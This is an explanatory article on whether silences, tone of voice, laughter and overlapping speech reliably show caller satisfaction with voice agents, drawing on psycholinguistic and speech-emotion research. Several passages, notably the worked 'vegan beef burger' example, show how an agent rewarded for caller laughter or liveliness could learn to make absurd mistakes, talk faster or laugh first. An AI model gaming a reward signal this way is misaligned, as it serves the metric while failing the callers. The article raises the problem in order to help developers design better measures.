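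Delay also changes when people speak. If an agent takes two seconds to respond, some callers will assume it didn't hear them and start again just as it begins to reply. The log then shows a barge-in and a restart, both caused by the agent's slowness. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics notes that short gaps are also harder to achieve on video calls, which is a milder version of the same problem.

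A per-speaker baseline won't necessarily fix this, because a person's reply times vary with the situation. Children in *Social Context Matters for Turn-Taking Dynamics* (2025) answered a parent faster than they answered an experimenter, and they were slower in a matching game than in conversation. A baseline that a developer collected with one version of an agent may be wrong for a slower version.

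The agent can also cut a silence short by speaking. If it asks "Are you still there?" after three seconds, the log can't contain a longer gap, so a caller who needed four seconds to find her order number looks the same as one who walked away from the phone. Asking after two seconds instead would lower the average gap without making callers more satisfied.

Developers can correct for some of this by recording the agent's delay and its waiting limit with every gap, and comparing only replies given under the same conditions. Timing the gap on the caller's device, where possible, would remove the travel time from the measurement.

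## What does tone of voice say?

Tone of voice is harder to measure than silence, which a developer can simply time. When the woman in the jigsaw call sighs about the ten-day delivery, software has to convert the sound into numbers and estimate an emotion from them. The developer then has to decide whether that emotion has anything to do with the agent.

### From sound to score

A phone line typically delivers 8,000 numbers a second, which trace the sound wave at the microphone. Software cuts this stream into frames of a few hundredths of a second and measures each one. Pitch is the rate at which the wave repeats, so a wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds has a pitch of 200 hertz. Energy, which roughly corresponds to loudness, is the square root of the average squared value. Voice quality is harder to measure, but one approximate measure is spectral tilt, or how steeply energy falls from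 low to high frequencies. Energy usually falls less steeply in a tense or shouting voice than in a soft, breathy one.

The software then summarises the frames for a whole utterance. *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog* (Ang, Dhillon and colleagues, 2002) used measurements such as the highest pitch, the longest pause and the number of vowels per second. The recordings came from people phoning automated travel-booking systems. A decision tree, which applies a series of tests such as whether the pitch rose above a certain value, sorted the utterances into "annoyed or frustrated" and everything else.

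Newer systems often replace the hand-picked measurements with a neural network already trained on a large amount of speech. The network turns the waveform into long lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number represents. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes a model that averages these lists over a recording and converts the average into three scores: arousal (how calm or agitated the speaker is), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). Other systems assign a category such as anger or sadness.

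Both kinds of system learn from people's judgements. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes this process for MSP-Podcast, a collection of more than 150,000 podcast clips. Annotators choose an emotion for each clip and rate its arousal, valence and dominance from one to seven. The clip's emotion label is decided by majority vote, and its scores are the average ratings. A model trained on these labels therefore predicts how listeners would judge a clip.

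### Why delight can look like fury

Furious and delighted callers may both speak loudly, quickly and at a high pitch. A customer might exclaim "Ten days!" because she needed the jigsaw tomorrow or because she expected to wait until spring. A classifier that ignores words can detect that she is excited, but it has much less evidence about whether she is pleased.

In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) had a speech synthesiser read the same text in a neutral voice and a frustrated one. An emotion recogniser rated the frustrated version higher in arousal in 76% of 706 pairs. Valence hardly changed, with a tiny average shift towards pleasant.

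Yet some models score valence reasonably well. Researchers usually measure this with the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{CCC}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

Here $x$ is the model's score, $y$ is the annotators' average, $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The coefficient is 1 only if the two scores always match, so a model that ranks every clip correctly but scores them all a point too high gets less than 1. The three-score model reached 0.744 for arousal and 0.638 for valence on MSP-Podcast.

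Part of the success in predicting valence from speech probably comes from the words. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) tested a model on emotionally flat synthetic speech in which only the text varied. The model's valence scores rose with positive wording and fell with negative wording, while its arousal scores didn't. The model had no transcript, so it must have picked up the wording from the sound. This sensitivity to wording is useful, but it can make sarcasm score as positive, as when a caller whose parcel is lost says "Oh, fantastic."

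In podcasts, at least, people agree no more on arousal than on valence. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports agreement of 0.27 for arousal and 0.33 for valence, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators also hear the words, which may help them judge valence.

### Actors and ordinary callers

Much of the optimism about recognising emotion comes from recordings of actors, who display one strong emotion on request. *How to find trouble in communication* (Batliner, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) compared an actor, 19 people reading sentences aloud, and 24 people making appointments with what they believed was a computer. A hidden person was in fact replying to the last group, following a fixed script of misunderstandings. The more realistic the setting, the less reliable prosody became as a sign of emotion. Users reported that they had become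 really annoyed, but they did not try to show it to a machine.

Audio models still recognise acted emotion much better than milder emotion. Seven of the eight models that Luo and colleagues tested recognised acted anger in 73% to 100% of recordings. When a synthetic voice was mildly frustrated and the words were neutral, none of the eight labelled more than 3.1% of clips as frustrated. Human listeners could hear some of this faint frustration, judging excerpts from the clips correctly 65.3% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

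*Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in real consultations. Three open-source models missed nearly all the sadness, fear, anger and surprise, yet they agreed with each other 90.8% of the time, presumably because they labelled most of the speech neutral. A developer who added a second classifier to check the first could easily mistake such agreement for accuracy.

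In the largest recent comparison, 93 research teams entered a 2025 challenge based on MSP-Podcast. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that combining audio models with text models worked well. But one entrant that used both scored only 39.8% at naming the emotion, on a measure that balances misses against false alarms and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. The team that came third at predicting the three scales averaged a concordance of about 0.60.

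Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025) won the contest for the three scales. In *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, they name disagreement between annotators as one of the main difficulties. Agreement on the emotion category is only 0.23 for MSP-Podcast, compared with 0.48 for IEMOCAP, a well-known collection of acted dialogues. Annotators couldn't settle on a category for 19.4% of the podcast clips, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues explain that the organisers leave such clips out of the test set. A developer can't leave out ambiguous callers, so the published scores probably overstate how well the systems would perform in use.

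### One frustrated word

People agree much more when the question is narrower. In *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged whether patients sounded frustrated in real calls from an automated agent that follows up on eye treatment. Agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.67 to 0.78. The task was easier than monitoring a live call, because the annotators could listen to the surrounding turns and the researchers had chosen equal numbers of frustrated and other turns.

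About 59% of what patients said to this agent was only one or two words long. In two calls, a patient answered a similar question with "Some of the time", and the annotators heard frustration in one answer but not in the other, although the transcribed words were the same. Across 30 calls, patients sounded frustrated in 39 one-word turns, and five language models found only three or four of these from the text.

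Adding the audio helped some models with some prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of the 39 when prompted to attend to delivery, but only four with the prompt the researchers used for text. Over turns of all lengths, audio improved the accuracy of two Gemini 2.5 models by an average of three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A newer Gemini model did worse with audio than with text.

Michael and colleagues also trained a classifier on the clinic's own recordings. It averaged 71.6% across frustrated and other turns, about as good as the best prompted model. In the 24 calls that the researchers hadn't balanced, 11.5% of turns were frustrated. A classifier that correctly labels 72% of each kind of turn would raise roughly three false alarms in those calls for every correct one. The researchers had looked for calls likely to contain frustration, so the ratio would be worse in ordinary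 calls. As with interruptions, penalizing the agent for these alarms would mostly punish replies that hadn't frustrated anyone.

### Speaking clearly to a machine

A caller whose phone agent has just booked the wrong city may answer, "I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston." Hirschberg, Litman and Swerts (2004) give this example and explain that people exaggerate their pronunciation to help the system. This often makes recognition worse, because the recogniser has mostly trained on ordinary speech. The caller may then speak even more carefully and be recognised even less accurately.

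When people repeat themselves to correct a speech system's mistake, they can sound angry. *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998) measured how their voices change. Twenty people filled in registration and car-rental forms by voice, using a simulated system that got about one entry in five wrong at random. When people repeated an entry, they paused 44% more often, and their pauses took up 40% more time. The speech itself became 8.5% longer. Loudness rose by less than half a decibel, and the highest pitch didn't change.

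Some errors were absurd, as when the system turned "Nancy Green" into "Sport Coupe". People smiled and laughed more at these than at other errors, but repeated themselves in almost the same way after both. The careful speech therefore seems to have been a response to being misheard, regardless of how people felt about it. The emotion was largely amusement, though, so the experiment doesn't show that angry people would sound the same. Most participants believed that changing how they spoke had fixed the errors, although the simulation had ignored those changes.

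Ang and colleagues instead studied people who were sometimes annoyed. Their labellers marked exaggerated pronunciation, pauses and raised voices separately from emotion. Of these three, only a raised voice helped to predict annoyance or frustration. However, slow speech also went with frustration in the automatic measurements, so a slow, clear answer may come from a patient caller or an irritated one.

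Loudness doesn't separate them perfectly either. *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Segedin and Zellou, 2022) cites a study by Bell and Gustafson in which people spoke more loudly and slowly after recognition errors. Pitch may be more informative. *Acoustic correlates of user response to error in human-computer dialogues* found that the highest pitch and the pitch range stood out most when callers to a travel system responded to errors. Those responses included frustration as well as corrections, which may be why pitch rose in those calls but not in the form-filling experiment.

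With newer assistants, people may speak carefully all the time. Cohn, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Speech Rate Adjustments in Conversations With an Amazon Alexa Socialbot*, recorded 35 students chatting with Alexa. The students spoke more slowly than they had in a test sentence beforehand, but didn't slow down further after errors. Their speed also wasn't clearly related to how they rated the conversation, though most ratings were favourable, so a weak relationship would have been hard to find.

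Students spoke faster when Alexa had just spoken faster. If a developer rewarded an agent when callers sounded lively, the agent could therefore raise its score by talking faster, without helping callers more.

### Upset, but not with the agent

Even a perfect record of how callers sound would not show how they feel. Scherer and Ceschi (2000) studied filmed conversations between baggage agents and airline passengers who had lost their luggage, an unusually good source of real irritation. Judges watched 40 passengers, and their ratings matched the agents' impressions better than they matched the passengers' own accounts of their feelings. Observers can evidently agree about what someone is showing and still be wrong about what that person feels, so high agreement between annotators would not solve this problem.

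Tone of voice also doesn't show what caused a feeling. In *Lost Luggage* (1997), Scherer and Ceschi asked 112 passengers to rate their emotions before and after speaking to the agent at the desk. The earlier rating was useful because the passengers' suitcases were already missing, and a recording of an angry passenger doesn't show whether the agent made things better or worse.

Suppose a man phones to close his late wife's mobile account. The agent tells him which document to send, cancels the next bill and doesn't make him repeat the date of her death. He speaks quietly and his voice breaks, so a classifier correctly labels him as sad. He then rates the call five out of five. A developer who lowers the reward for sadness would penalise the agent for handling a hard call well, and more accurate emotion recognition would not help.

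Measuring how his tone changes during the call would help if he sounds sad throughout. But he may begin composed and start to cry when the agent says it is sorry for his loss. His voice would sound more distressed right after one of the kindest things the agent did. A reviewer who read the transcript would immediately understand why.

The mismatch can also go the other way. A caller may say a cheerful goodbye although the agent hasn't met her needs.

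Tone can still be related to satisfaction on average. Luo and colleagues cite Ravi and colleagues (2026), who found that the emotion in people's tone predicted their satisfaction with voice assistants beyond what could be predicted from their words. *Towards Continuous Estimation of Dissatisfaction in Spoken Dialog* (Ward, Avila and Alarcon, 2021) used prosody to predict when someone was dissatisfied in conversations between people. Its predictions scored 0.62, against a baseline of 0.39, on a measure that mainly penalises false alarms. However, the recordings contained a lot of dissatisfaction, and people may show annoyance in their voice more readily to another person than to a machine.

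### Adding words and a baseline

The travel-booking calls show how much tone adds to other clues. This table gives the accuracy of Ang and colleagues' models at detecting annoyance or frustration, where guessing would score 50%:

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Word sequences alone | 65.6% |
| Whether the caller was repeating or correcting something | 69.8% |
| Prosody | 71.1% |
| Prosody and repeats or corrections | 75.2% |

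Two human labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and predictions from prosody alone matched the final labels almost as often. But knowing that a caller was repeating or correcting something was nearly as useful as prosody. The word model was much simpler than today's language models, which would probably get more from the same transcript. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024) also found that repetition and negation were strong signs of frustration in a deployed system, while a list of rude and negative words missed most cases.

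Batliner and colleagues concluded that developers should look for trouble in the conversation instead of particular emotions. Their script made trouble easy to observe by giving users the same useless messages several times. When the system first said that an appointment at four in the morning was impossible, one man politely explained that he was free from eight until two. Later he called the system a "snore-bag" and repeated the date and time with pauses between the words. Across the 24 dialogues, users delivered 83% of their repetitions in some unusual way like this. Repetition shows that something has gone wrong even when the caller is only speaking clearly, so the developer doesn't need to determine whether he is angry.

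Ang and colleagues set a baseline for each caller by estimating pitch range from the first five utterances, which worked almost as well as using the whole call. Their callers weren't making real trips and were rarely frustrated at the start. Someone who phones to complain may be furious from the first word, in which case the baseline would reflect their furious voice instead of their normal one.

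The first five utterances of a call may contain very little speech if most of them are "yes" or "no". But a baseline from conversations with people would not be a good substitute, because Cohn and colleagues found that people spoke louder, at a lower pitch and with less variation in pitch to Siri than to a human voice, even when both made the same mistakes.

When a caller raises her voice to repeat "No, four", her words already show the error, and her tone can at most suggest how much it bothered her. Tone matters more in an answer like "Fine", where there is little other evidence, but short answers are hard to judge. The best model in the eye-clinic study averaged only 60% on one-word turns when given the audio, compared with 80% on turns of more than 20 words.

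## What does laughter say?

People often laugh when nothing funny has happened, which makes laughter a doubtful reward signal even though it is far easier to hear than irritation in a one-word answer. *Linguistic patterning of laughter in human-socialbot interactions* (2024) reports that the psychologist Robert Provine studied 1,200 laughs in everyday conversation and found that only 10% to 20% had anything to do with humour. Many followed remarks like "I've got to go now". Speakers also laughed more than their listeners, so a caller who laughs after speaking may not be reacting to anything the agent did.

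### Laughing about trouble

People also laugh while describing their own problems. *Understanding mixed emotions in organized helping through emotionography* explains that they do this to show they are coping. Jefferson (1984), in *On the organization of laughter in talk about troubles*, examined when a listener may properly laugh too. Usually the listener takes the problem seriously instead of laughing.

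A caller might tell an energy company, "We've had no boiler since Tuesday, ha ha, I'm washing in a saucepan." She isn't enjoying herself, and an agent that laughed along would be treating her cold house as a joke. A developer who rewarded the laugh would wrongly credit the agent with pleasing her.

Laughter can also soften a complaint. *Understanding mixed emotions in organized helping through emotionography* describes a call, recorded by Potter and Hepburn, in which a caller discussing a troubling family nearby called one of the children a "porker". She laughed partway through the word, which showed that she knew it might be out of place. Some of the calls a developer most needs to review will therefore contain laughter, and a classifier that scores every laugh as positive will score those calls too highly.

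### Spontaneous and deliberate laughter

A developer might want to use only the laughs that people can't help as a reward signal. *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies* (Bryant, Fessler et al., 2018) tested how well listeners can tell these spontaneous laughs from deliberate ones. It used 18 spontaneous laughs from conversations between friends and 18 deliberate laughs from women who had been told "now laugh". The 884 listeners judged 64% of the laughs correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

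A statistical model did better, at about 77%. It relied most on how much of each laugh was unvoiced, meaning breathy noise made without vibrating the vocal folds. Spontaneous laughs had more of this noise. *‘Should we laugh?’* summarises an experiment by Lavan and colleagues in which spontaneous laughs were also higher in pitch, longer overall and quieter on average than deliberate ones.

Callers' laughs would probably be harder to sort than laboratory ones. Bryant and colleagues compared recordings of friends having fun and strangers laughing on command, whereas a caller's polite laugh may be partly deliberate and partly real. They also note that earlier researchers had linked voiced (tuneful) laughter both to pleasant feelings and to listeners' judgements that a laugh is fake. If a developer rewarded voiced laughs most, the agent might earn its points mainly from polite callers.

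Even a perfect laughter detector would not show whether the agent had done its job well. A caller can find a terrible agent very funny, and she can politely force a laugh at a weak joke from an agent that has just solved her problem.

### Laughing with someone and laughing at them

A speaker can invite others to laugh by laughing first. If the listener doesn't join in, the speaker stops sooner, according to Jefferson's work as described in *Emotion in languaging*. Shared laughter can also get a conversation past an awkward moment. In an example from Samtalegrammatik's *Laughter as a means to downplay*, two people are arranging to meet, and one says something the other doesn't properly answer. The first speaker laughs at the absurdly long time they are discussing, the other joins in and says okay, and they carry on planning.

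Laughing at something the speaker meant seriously is quite different. In *Don't make me laugh*, Clift (2016) analyses a family dinner at which fourteen-year-old Virginia begs her brother Wesley to help talk their mother into raising her allowance. He looks at her for 0.4 seconds and bursts out laughing, which treats her request as preposterous. His girlfriend joins in, laughing with Wesley and at Virginia.

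The same thing could happen to an agent on speakerphone. If two flatmates laugh together at its useless answer, a laughter detector would correctly register that they are having a good time.

### A partner that doesn't laugh

Most speech agents can't join in when someone invites them to laugh. For *Linguistic patterning of laughter in human-socialbot interactions*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, had 76 students chat for ten minutes with Alexa socialbots, experimental programs that university teams had built for an Amazon competition. The bots never laughed, and they commented on the students' laughter only by asking "Is that laughter I hear?" after telling a joke.

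Thirty-three students never laughed, and the other 43 laughed about three times each. An earlier study of friendly human conversations of similar length found an average of 5.8 times. The students may have laughed less because they expected no response, or because they were matching a partner that never laughed.

The students' laughs were also short, averaging 0.79 seconds. That could mean they weren't very amused, but people also cut a laugh short when nobody joins in. A developer who compared laughter in an agent's calls with laughter in calls with human staff would therefore rate the agent lower partly because it is a machine.

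Letting the agent laugh creates other problems. *I Know Your Feelings Before You Do* (2023) analyses a demonstration in which a robot chose its response from the sound of the user's laugh. It laughed politely after a laugh with flat pitch and moderate power, and more heartily after a long, unsteady one. It stayed silent when the user laughed only to relieve embarrassment. This is promising, but it is one demonstration, and an agent can't work out the caller's situation, such as having no boiler, from the sound of a laugh.

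People tend to laugh when they hear laughter, so an agent that laughs also affects the measurement. If every laugh from the caller counted as a reward, the agent could increase its reward by laughing first.

### What users laugh at

Half of the laughs in the Alexa conversations, 69 of 136, came after the bot said something that didn't fit. In 48 cases the remark was inappropriate or socially awkward. One bot began a joke by asking what a dog's favourite food is. The student guessed "Meat?", and the bot replied, "Meat is a great name for a dog." The student laughed, but later wrote that the mistake had made the conversation awkward.

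Among the students who laughed, the Davis researchers found no clear relationship between how often a student laughed and how that student rated the conversation. With only 43 people, they could have missed a weak one. They then played 56 of the laughs, without the surrounding conversation, to 25 other students. Neither the length of a laugh nor whether it was voiced clearly affected how positive it sounded to these listeners.

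People also laugh at machines out of embarrassment. The Davis researchers cite Soury and Devillers (2014), who found that most laughs at videos expressed amusement, while embarrassed laughter was much more common when people repeated a tongue twister with a small humanoid robot called Nao. In other sessions with Nao, Tahon and Devillers (2015) found 140 positive laughs, averaging 1.88 seconds, and 117 negative ones, averaging 0.99 seconds.

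Length may not reliably separate good laughs from bad ones, however. In a second set of recordings, the laughs that their classifier labelled positive averaged only 1.12 seconds, so a cut-off halfway between the first two averages would count a typical positive laugh from the second set as negative. Laughter makes more sense as a reward for a machine whose only job is to be funny, such as a joke-telling robot that Weber and colleagues (2018) trained on it.

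### Smiling at a broken form

Research on faces offers a parallel. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, asked 27 graduate students to try out a rigged web form. The form rejected their entries, then made them solve nearly impossible puzzles to prove they were human and rejected every answer. It ended with a question about why they hadn't finished within two minutes like most people. Close to 90% of the students smiled while frustrated, although they were alone in the room.

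In a separate experiment, 15 company employees described a frustrating experience while trying to look and sound frustrated. Only about 10% of them smiled. Software that used both face and voice to distinguish frustration, delight and a neutral state averaged 82% accuracy on this acted material, but only 42% on the students' real reactions. A system trained on acted frustration may therefore wrongly learn that frustrated people don't smile.

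Ten people also watched 34 silent clips of the graduate students smiling, either as they filled out the form or as they watched a funny video afterwards. The viewers recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. A classifier that tracked how each smile grew and faded classified 92% of the clips correctly, though 34 clips are too few to show that it would work on other people.

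Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students may have smiled to be polite or to cope. People may laugh for the same reasons, but the experiment didn't measure how often frustrated people laugh. The researchers noticed some laughter in a pilot version, when people felt awkward about speaking to the camera for the first time. A caller who has never talked to a speech agent might likewise laugh at its greeting, before it has done anything well or badly.

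### The vegan beef burger

*Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (2023) includes an example that the researcher Maraev made up. A customer orders a vegan bean burger, the system asks them to confirm a "vegan beef burger", and the customer laughs. Maraev treats laughter like this as negative feedback, and in reply to a yes-or-no question it can mean "no".

Now let a developer award one point for each laugh. (All the numbers here are invented.) The agent repeats the order correctly 95% of the time and makes an absurd mistake 5% of the time. Customers laugh at 60% of the mistakes and 5% of the correct replies, so a mistake earns 0.6 points on average and a correct reply earns 0.05. If the developer also penalises the agent for drifting from its starting version, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, the best possible score comes from choosing replies with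 probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a penalty of $\beta=0.2$, mistakes get a weight of $0.05\times e^{3}\approx 1.00$ and correct replies get $0.95\times e^{0.25}\approx 1.22$, so mistakes would make up 45% of the agent's replies. Halving the penalty would raise that to 93%. The agent can learn this without understanding humour, because training only has to reinforce a mistake that it already makes occasionally.

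Checking the reply against the logged order may not reveal the error, because the log's transcript comes from the same speech recogniser that misheard the customer and may also contain "beef". Her next words are better evidence, especially if they are a correction such as "No, bean!" Running a better recogniser over the recording might also reveal the error.

The timing of the laugh can help locate the problem. *The effects of processing and sequence organization* explains that people often laugh as soon as they recognise what is funny instead of waiting for the speaker to finish. A laugh that starts on "beef" therefore suggests which word caused it. The customer usually isn't trying to take the turn, so the developer shouldn't log this laugh as a barge-in.

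A better reward would leave out the laugh and subtract a point when the customer corrects the agent. If customers correct 90% of mistakes and wrongly "correct" 1% of accurate replies, the same formula with $\beta=0.2$ reduces mistakes from 5% to less than 0.1%, provided the agent can hear the difference between "bean" and "beef".

If the customer laughs and says nothing more, the developer has no correction to score. The agent can still respond to the laugh during the call by asking her again what she wants before it places the order.

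## Do these signals mean the same thing for every speaker?

In English phone calls, a late "yes" often comes with reservations. A developer can use the same rule in Copenhagen or Tokyo only if people there normally answer at about the same speed, and many observers have reported that they don't. Nordic speakers have a reputation for leaving long silences between turns, although *The Origin of Protoconversation* notes that these reports came without systematic measurements. By contrast, *Turn‐Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed‐Hearing Dyads* cites ethnographic reports that Italians tolerate simultaneous speech better than English speakers do.

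### How fast people answer in ten languages

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) tested such claims on video recordings of informal talk in ten languages: English, Italian, Dutch, Danish, Japanese, Korean, Lao, Tzeltal (from Mexico), Yélî Dnye (from Papua New Guinea) and ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (from Namibia). The study measured the time from the end of a yes-or-no question to the start of the reply.

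The average delay between a question and its reply was 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469, according to a review by Horton and Singleton (2022), *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. A reply that starts before the question ends counts as a negative delay and offsets later replies, so the Japanese average can be close to zero even if people didn't answer instantly every time.

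In all ten languages, people tended to avoid both long silences and talking at once. The same four factors predicted how quickly they replied, including whether the reply answered the question at all. Replies that confirmed what the questioner had suggested came sooner than replies that didn't, so a delay seems to be a mild warning of "no" well beyond English. Replies also came sooner when they included a nod, a shake of the head or a squint, and when the questioner was looking at the other person. A phone agent can't detect these gestures or where people are looking.

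The old reputations look exaggerated but not baseless, since Danes were slow by about a quarter of a second. Stivers and colleagues suspect that people are so sensitive to the tempo of conversation that even this small difference can feel like a completely different way of talking.

A developer who deducted a point for every reply after 700 milliseconds would partly be measuring which language the caller spoke. That was about the threshold for a suspiciously late reply in Kendrick and Torreira's English phone calls. A Japanese speaker would have to answer almost 700 milliseconds later than the Japanese average to cross it, but a Danish speaker would have to answer only about 230 milliseconds later than the Danish average. The comparison is rough, because the threshold comes from invitations and requests over the phone and the averages come from questions asked face to face.

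The threshold would not work for some languages. In Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language discussed in *Expanded transition spaces*, the gap between question and answer averaged 750 milliseconds across 62 examples, and about half of all silences in the same conversations lasted more than 900 milliseconds. The paper's methods differ from those of Stivers and colleagues, so the exact difference between their results is uncertain, but the threshold would class an ordinary Garrwa answer as late.

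### One silence, three audiences

Those studies timed speakers, while *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence* (Roberts, Margutti and Takano, 2011) examined how listeners interpret a silence. The researchers created phone conversations based on a real call between friends, with versions in American English, Italian and Japanese. One person made a request or gave an opinion, and the other replied after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. Native speakers in each country rated what they heard.

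In all three countries, ratings fell as the silence grew longer. The average ratings also differed between countries, which Roberts and colleagues took as a sign that people have different expectations of agreement. A developer can therefore probably treat a lengthening silence as a negative signal in all three languages, but shouldn't give a silence of a given length the same score in each.

The different averages are also a problem for anyone who buys satisfaction labels. If annotators in Ohio rate calls from Osaka, their labels may reflect how much agreement people expect in Ohio. The experiment doesn't show how large this error would be, because the participants judged conversations in their own language.

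### How often people talk at once

Earlier comparisons of overlap in Japanese and English contradicted each other. *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speech Overlaps in Conversation* (Yuan, Liberman and Cieri, 2007) mentions one in which 45% of Japanese talk overlapped, compared with 5% of English, and another in which Japanese speakers overlapped less than English speakers. A developer could have used these comparisons to justify very different penalties for overlap.

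They made their own comparison using 522 phone calls between friends or relatives in Arabic, English, German, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish. Software used loudness to work out when each side was talking during five minutes of each call. It then separated overlaps where one person took over before the other had finished from those where one person spoke in the middle of the other's turn, as people do with backchannels.

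Earlier researchers had claimed that Japanese listeners give more backchannels than English-speaking ones. Yuan and colleagues mainly noticed that Japanese speakers started their turns slightly early, overlapping the other person, more often than speakers of the other five languages did. Japanese callers also changed turns more often, which gave them more chances to overlap, but the difference remained when the researchers calculated overlaps as a share of utterances.

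The timing of answers to questions varies at least as much. *Turn-timing in signed conversations* reports that, across the ten languages Stivers and colleagues studied, the share of answers that began at least 120 milliseconds before the question ended ranged from 13.5% in Lao to 40% in Japanese. Sign Language of the Netherlands, at 29.8%, falls inside that range.

More recent recordings also show frequent overlap in Japanese. *DuplexChat* (2026) compares about 700 English dialogues with about 900 Japanese ones and finds more changes of speaker, more backchannels and more simultaneous speech in Japanese. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests full-duplex models on natural conversations in both languages, and counts a change of speaker as a barge-in if the two people overlap for more than 0.4 seconds. About an hour of Japanese contained 269 barge-ins (44% of all changes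 of speaker), and about an hour of English contained 119 (31%). The recordings come from different collections, so some of the difference may be due to who was talking to whom.

These counts depend on where researchers draw the line between a backchannel and a turn. Fukuda and colleagues treat speech of up to 0.8 seconds as a backchannel and anything longer as a turn. Suppose a Japanese listener agrees by saying "sō, sō, sō, sō" ("yes, yes, yes, yes") for a full second. This rule counts her response as a turn, so if she said it while the agent was talking, a developer might log her encouragement as a barge-in. *DuplexChat* would also count it as a turn, because it lasts at least a second and has more than three words, either of which is enough under its rule.

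Overlap varies among speakers of one language too. Yuan and colleagues also analysed 5,455 English calls between strangers. Women overlapped more than men did, and both sexes overlapped more when the other person was a woman. These calls can't show whether callers react to synthetic voices in the same way, but if they do, a developer could reduce the agent's penalties just by giving it a man's voice.

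How often people took over early also depended on the topic, averaging 5.8 times per person in five minutes on one topic and 10.3 times on another. A shop's complaints line and its order line might therefore have quite different overlap rates even if the agent were equally good on both.

Strangers overlapped far less than friends and relatives did. If people also relax with an agent they use every day, they will overlap with it more over time, and a penalty for overlap will make the agent seem to be getting worse.

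People also tend to match how often their partner overlaps. The number of times one person took over early had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of times the other did, compared with 0.23 for speaking in the middle of a turn. One person may have been adapting to the other, or both may have been enjoying a lively conversation. In either case, how often a user overlaps depends partly on the conversation, so the developer can't treat it as a fixed habit.

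### A dinner in Oakland

The same overlap can please one listener and unsettle another. In 1978, the linguist Deborah Tannen recorded two and a half hours of talk among six people at a Thanksgiving dinner in Oakland, California. She and two others were New Yorkers of East European Jewish background. In *New York Jewish Conversational Style*, Tannen (1981) explains that the New Yorkers talked fast, avoided gaps and overlapped with people to show interest. The other three guests took the overlaps to mean that the New Yorkers weren't paying attention.

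One of those guests, a sign-language interpreter called David, was describing the Berkeley sign for Christmas, which has to do with the decorations. Loudly and without a pause, Tannen asked whether he had worked out the connection himself or been told it. He hesitated. She assumed her question had been unclear and quickly explained it, which made him hesitate more. Just as they had sorted this out, Peter, another New Yorker, asked an equally sudden question about learning new signs, and David hesitated again. He felt "caught off guard" and "on the spot".

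Tannen later turned to Peter and asked, just as suddenly, "Do you read?" He was surprised too, and repeated the question after a pause. But he soon told her about a novel, and then they were talking at the same time as they compared how little they slept and who spent longer cooking.

Tannen studied only one dinner, and she was analysing her own friends and herself. But she played the recording to everyone afterwards, and their comments showed that each group had misunderstood what the other intended. Tannen overlapped with both men and only one of them minded, which is a good reason to doubt that a developer can learn what an overlap means by studying only the speaker who overlaps.

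The two styles also made each other more extreme, because Tannen rushed David when he paused, which made him pause more. An agent that jumps in with clarifications when a caller hesitates could likewise make the caller hesitate more. A developer who calculated the caller's usual pause length from these calls would conclude that he was a hesitant person.

### Accents, tone and laughter

Tannen begins with another conversation, in which a woman asks a man how often his acting group works. He asks whether she means rehearsals or performances, and she quickly answers, "Both." He misreads her speed, laughs uneasily, tells her she said it "like a bullet", and asks whether her aggressiveness is why her marriage broke up.

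Software could make the same mistake. The New Yorkers at the dinner suddenly changed their pitch and loudness when something interested them. Emotion classifiers rely on similar changes to detect arousal, so they could give a New Yorker enjoying a chat the same score as an agitated caller from somewhere else.

People who label recordings for these classifiers may also mistake an accent for emotion. Tannen describes an experiment by Van Antwerp and Maxwell in which people from the Washington, D.C., area judged how employable various speakers sounded. Their comments on a woman from northern New Jersey, who talked much like a New Yorker, included "a little too energetic" and "sounded aggressive". If these judges labelled calls for a classifier, the classifier might learn to treat her accent as a sign of irritation. The developer might not notice, because annotators with the same prejudice would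 agree with each other.

A classifier can also miss emotion, as Yeung and colleagues found when they tested models on Mandarin medical consultations. Their result doesn't show whether the problem was the language, the clinic or the mildness of real emotion, so a developer would have to retest a classifier in each new country.

In a study by Bryant and colleagues, listeners from 21 societies sorted spontaneous laughs from deliberate ones, so some of the difference must be audible across cultures. However, they all judged the same set of laughs, so the experiment doesn't show how often people in each society laugh or what makes them laugh. A developer would need to know both before using laughter to compare an agent's performance in two countries.

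### Callers who need more time

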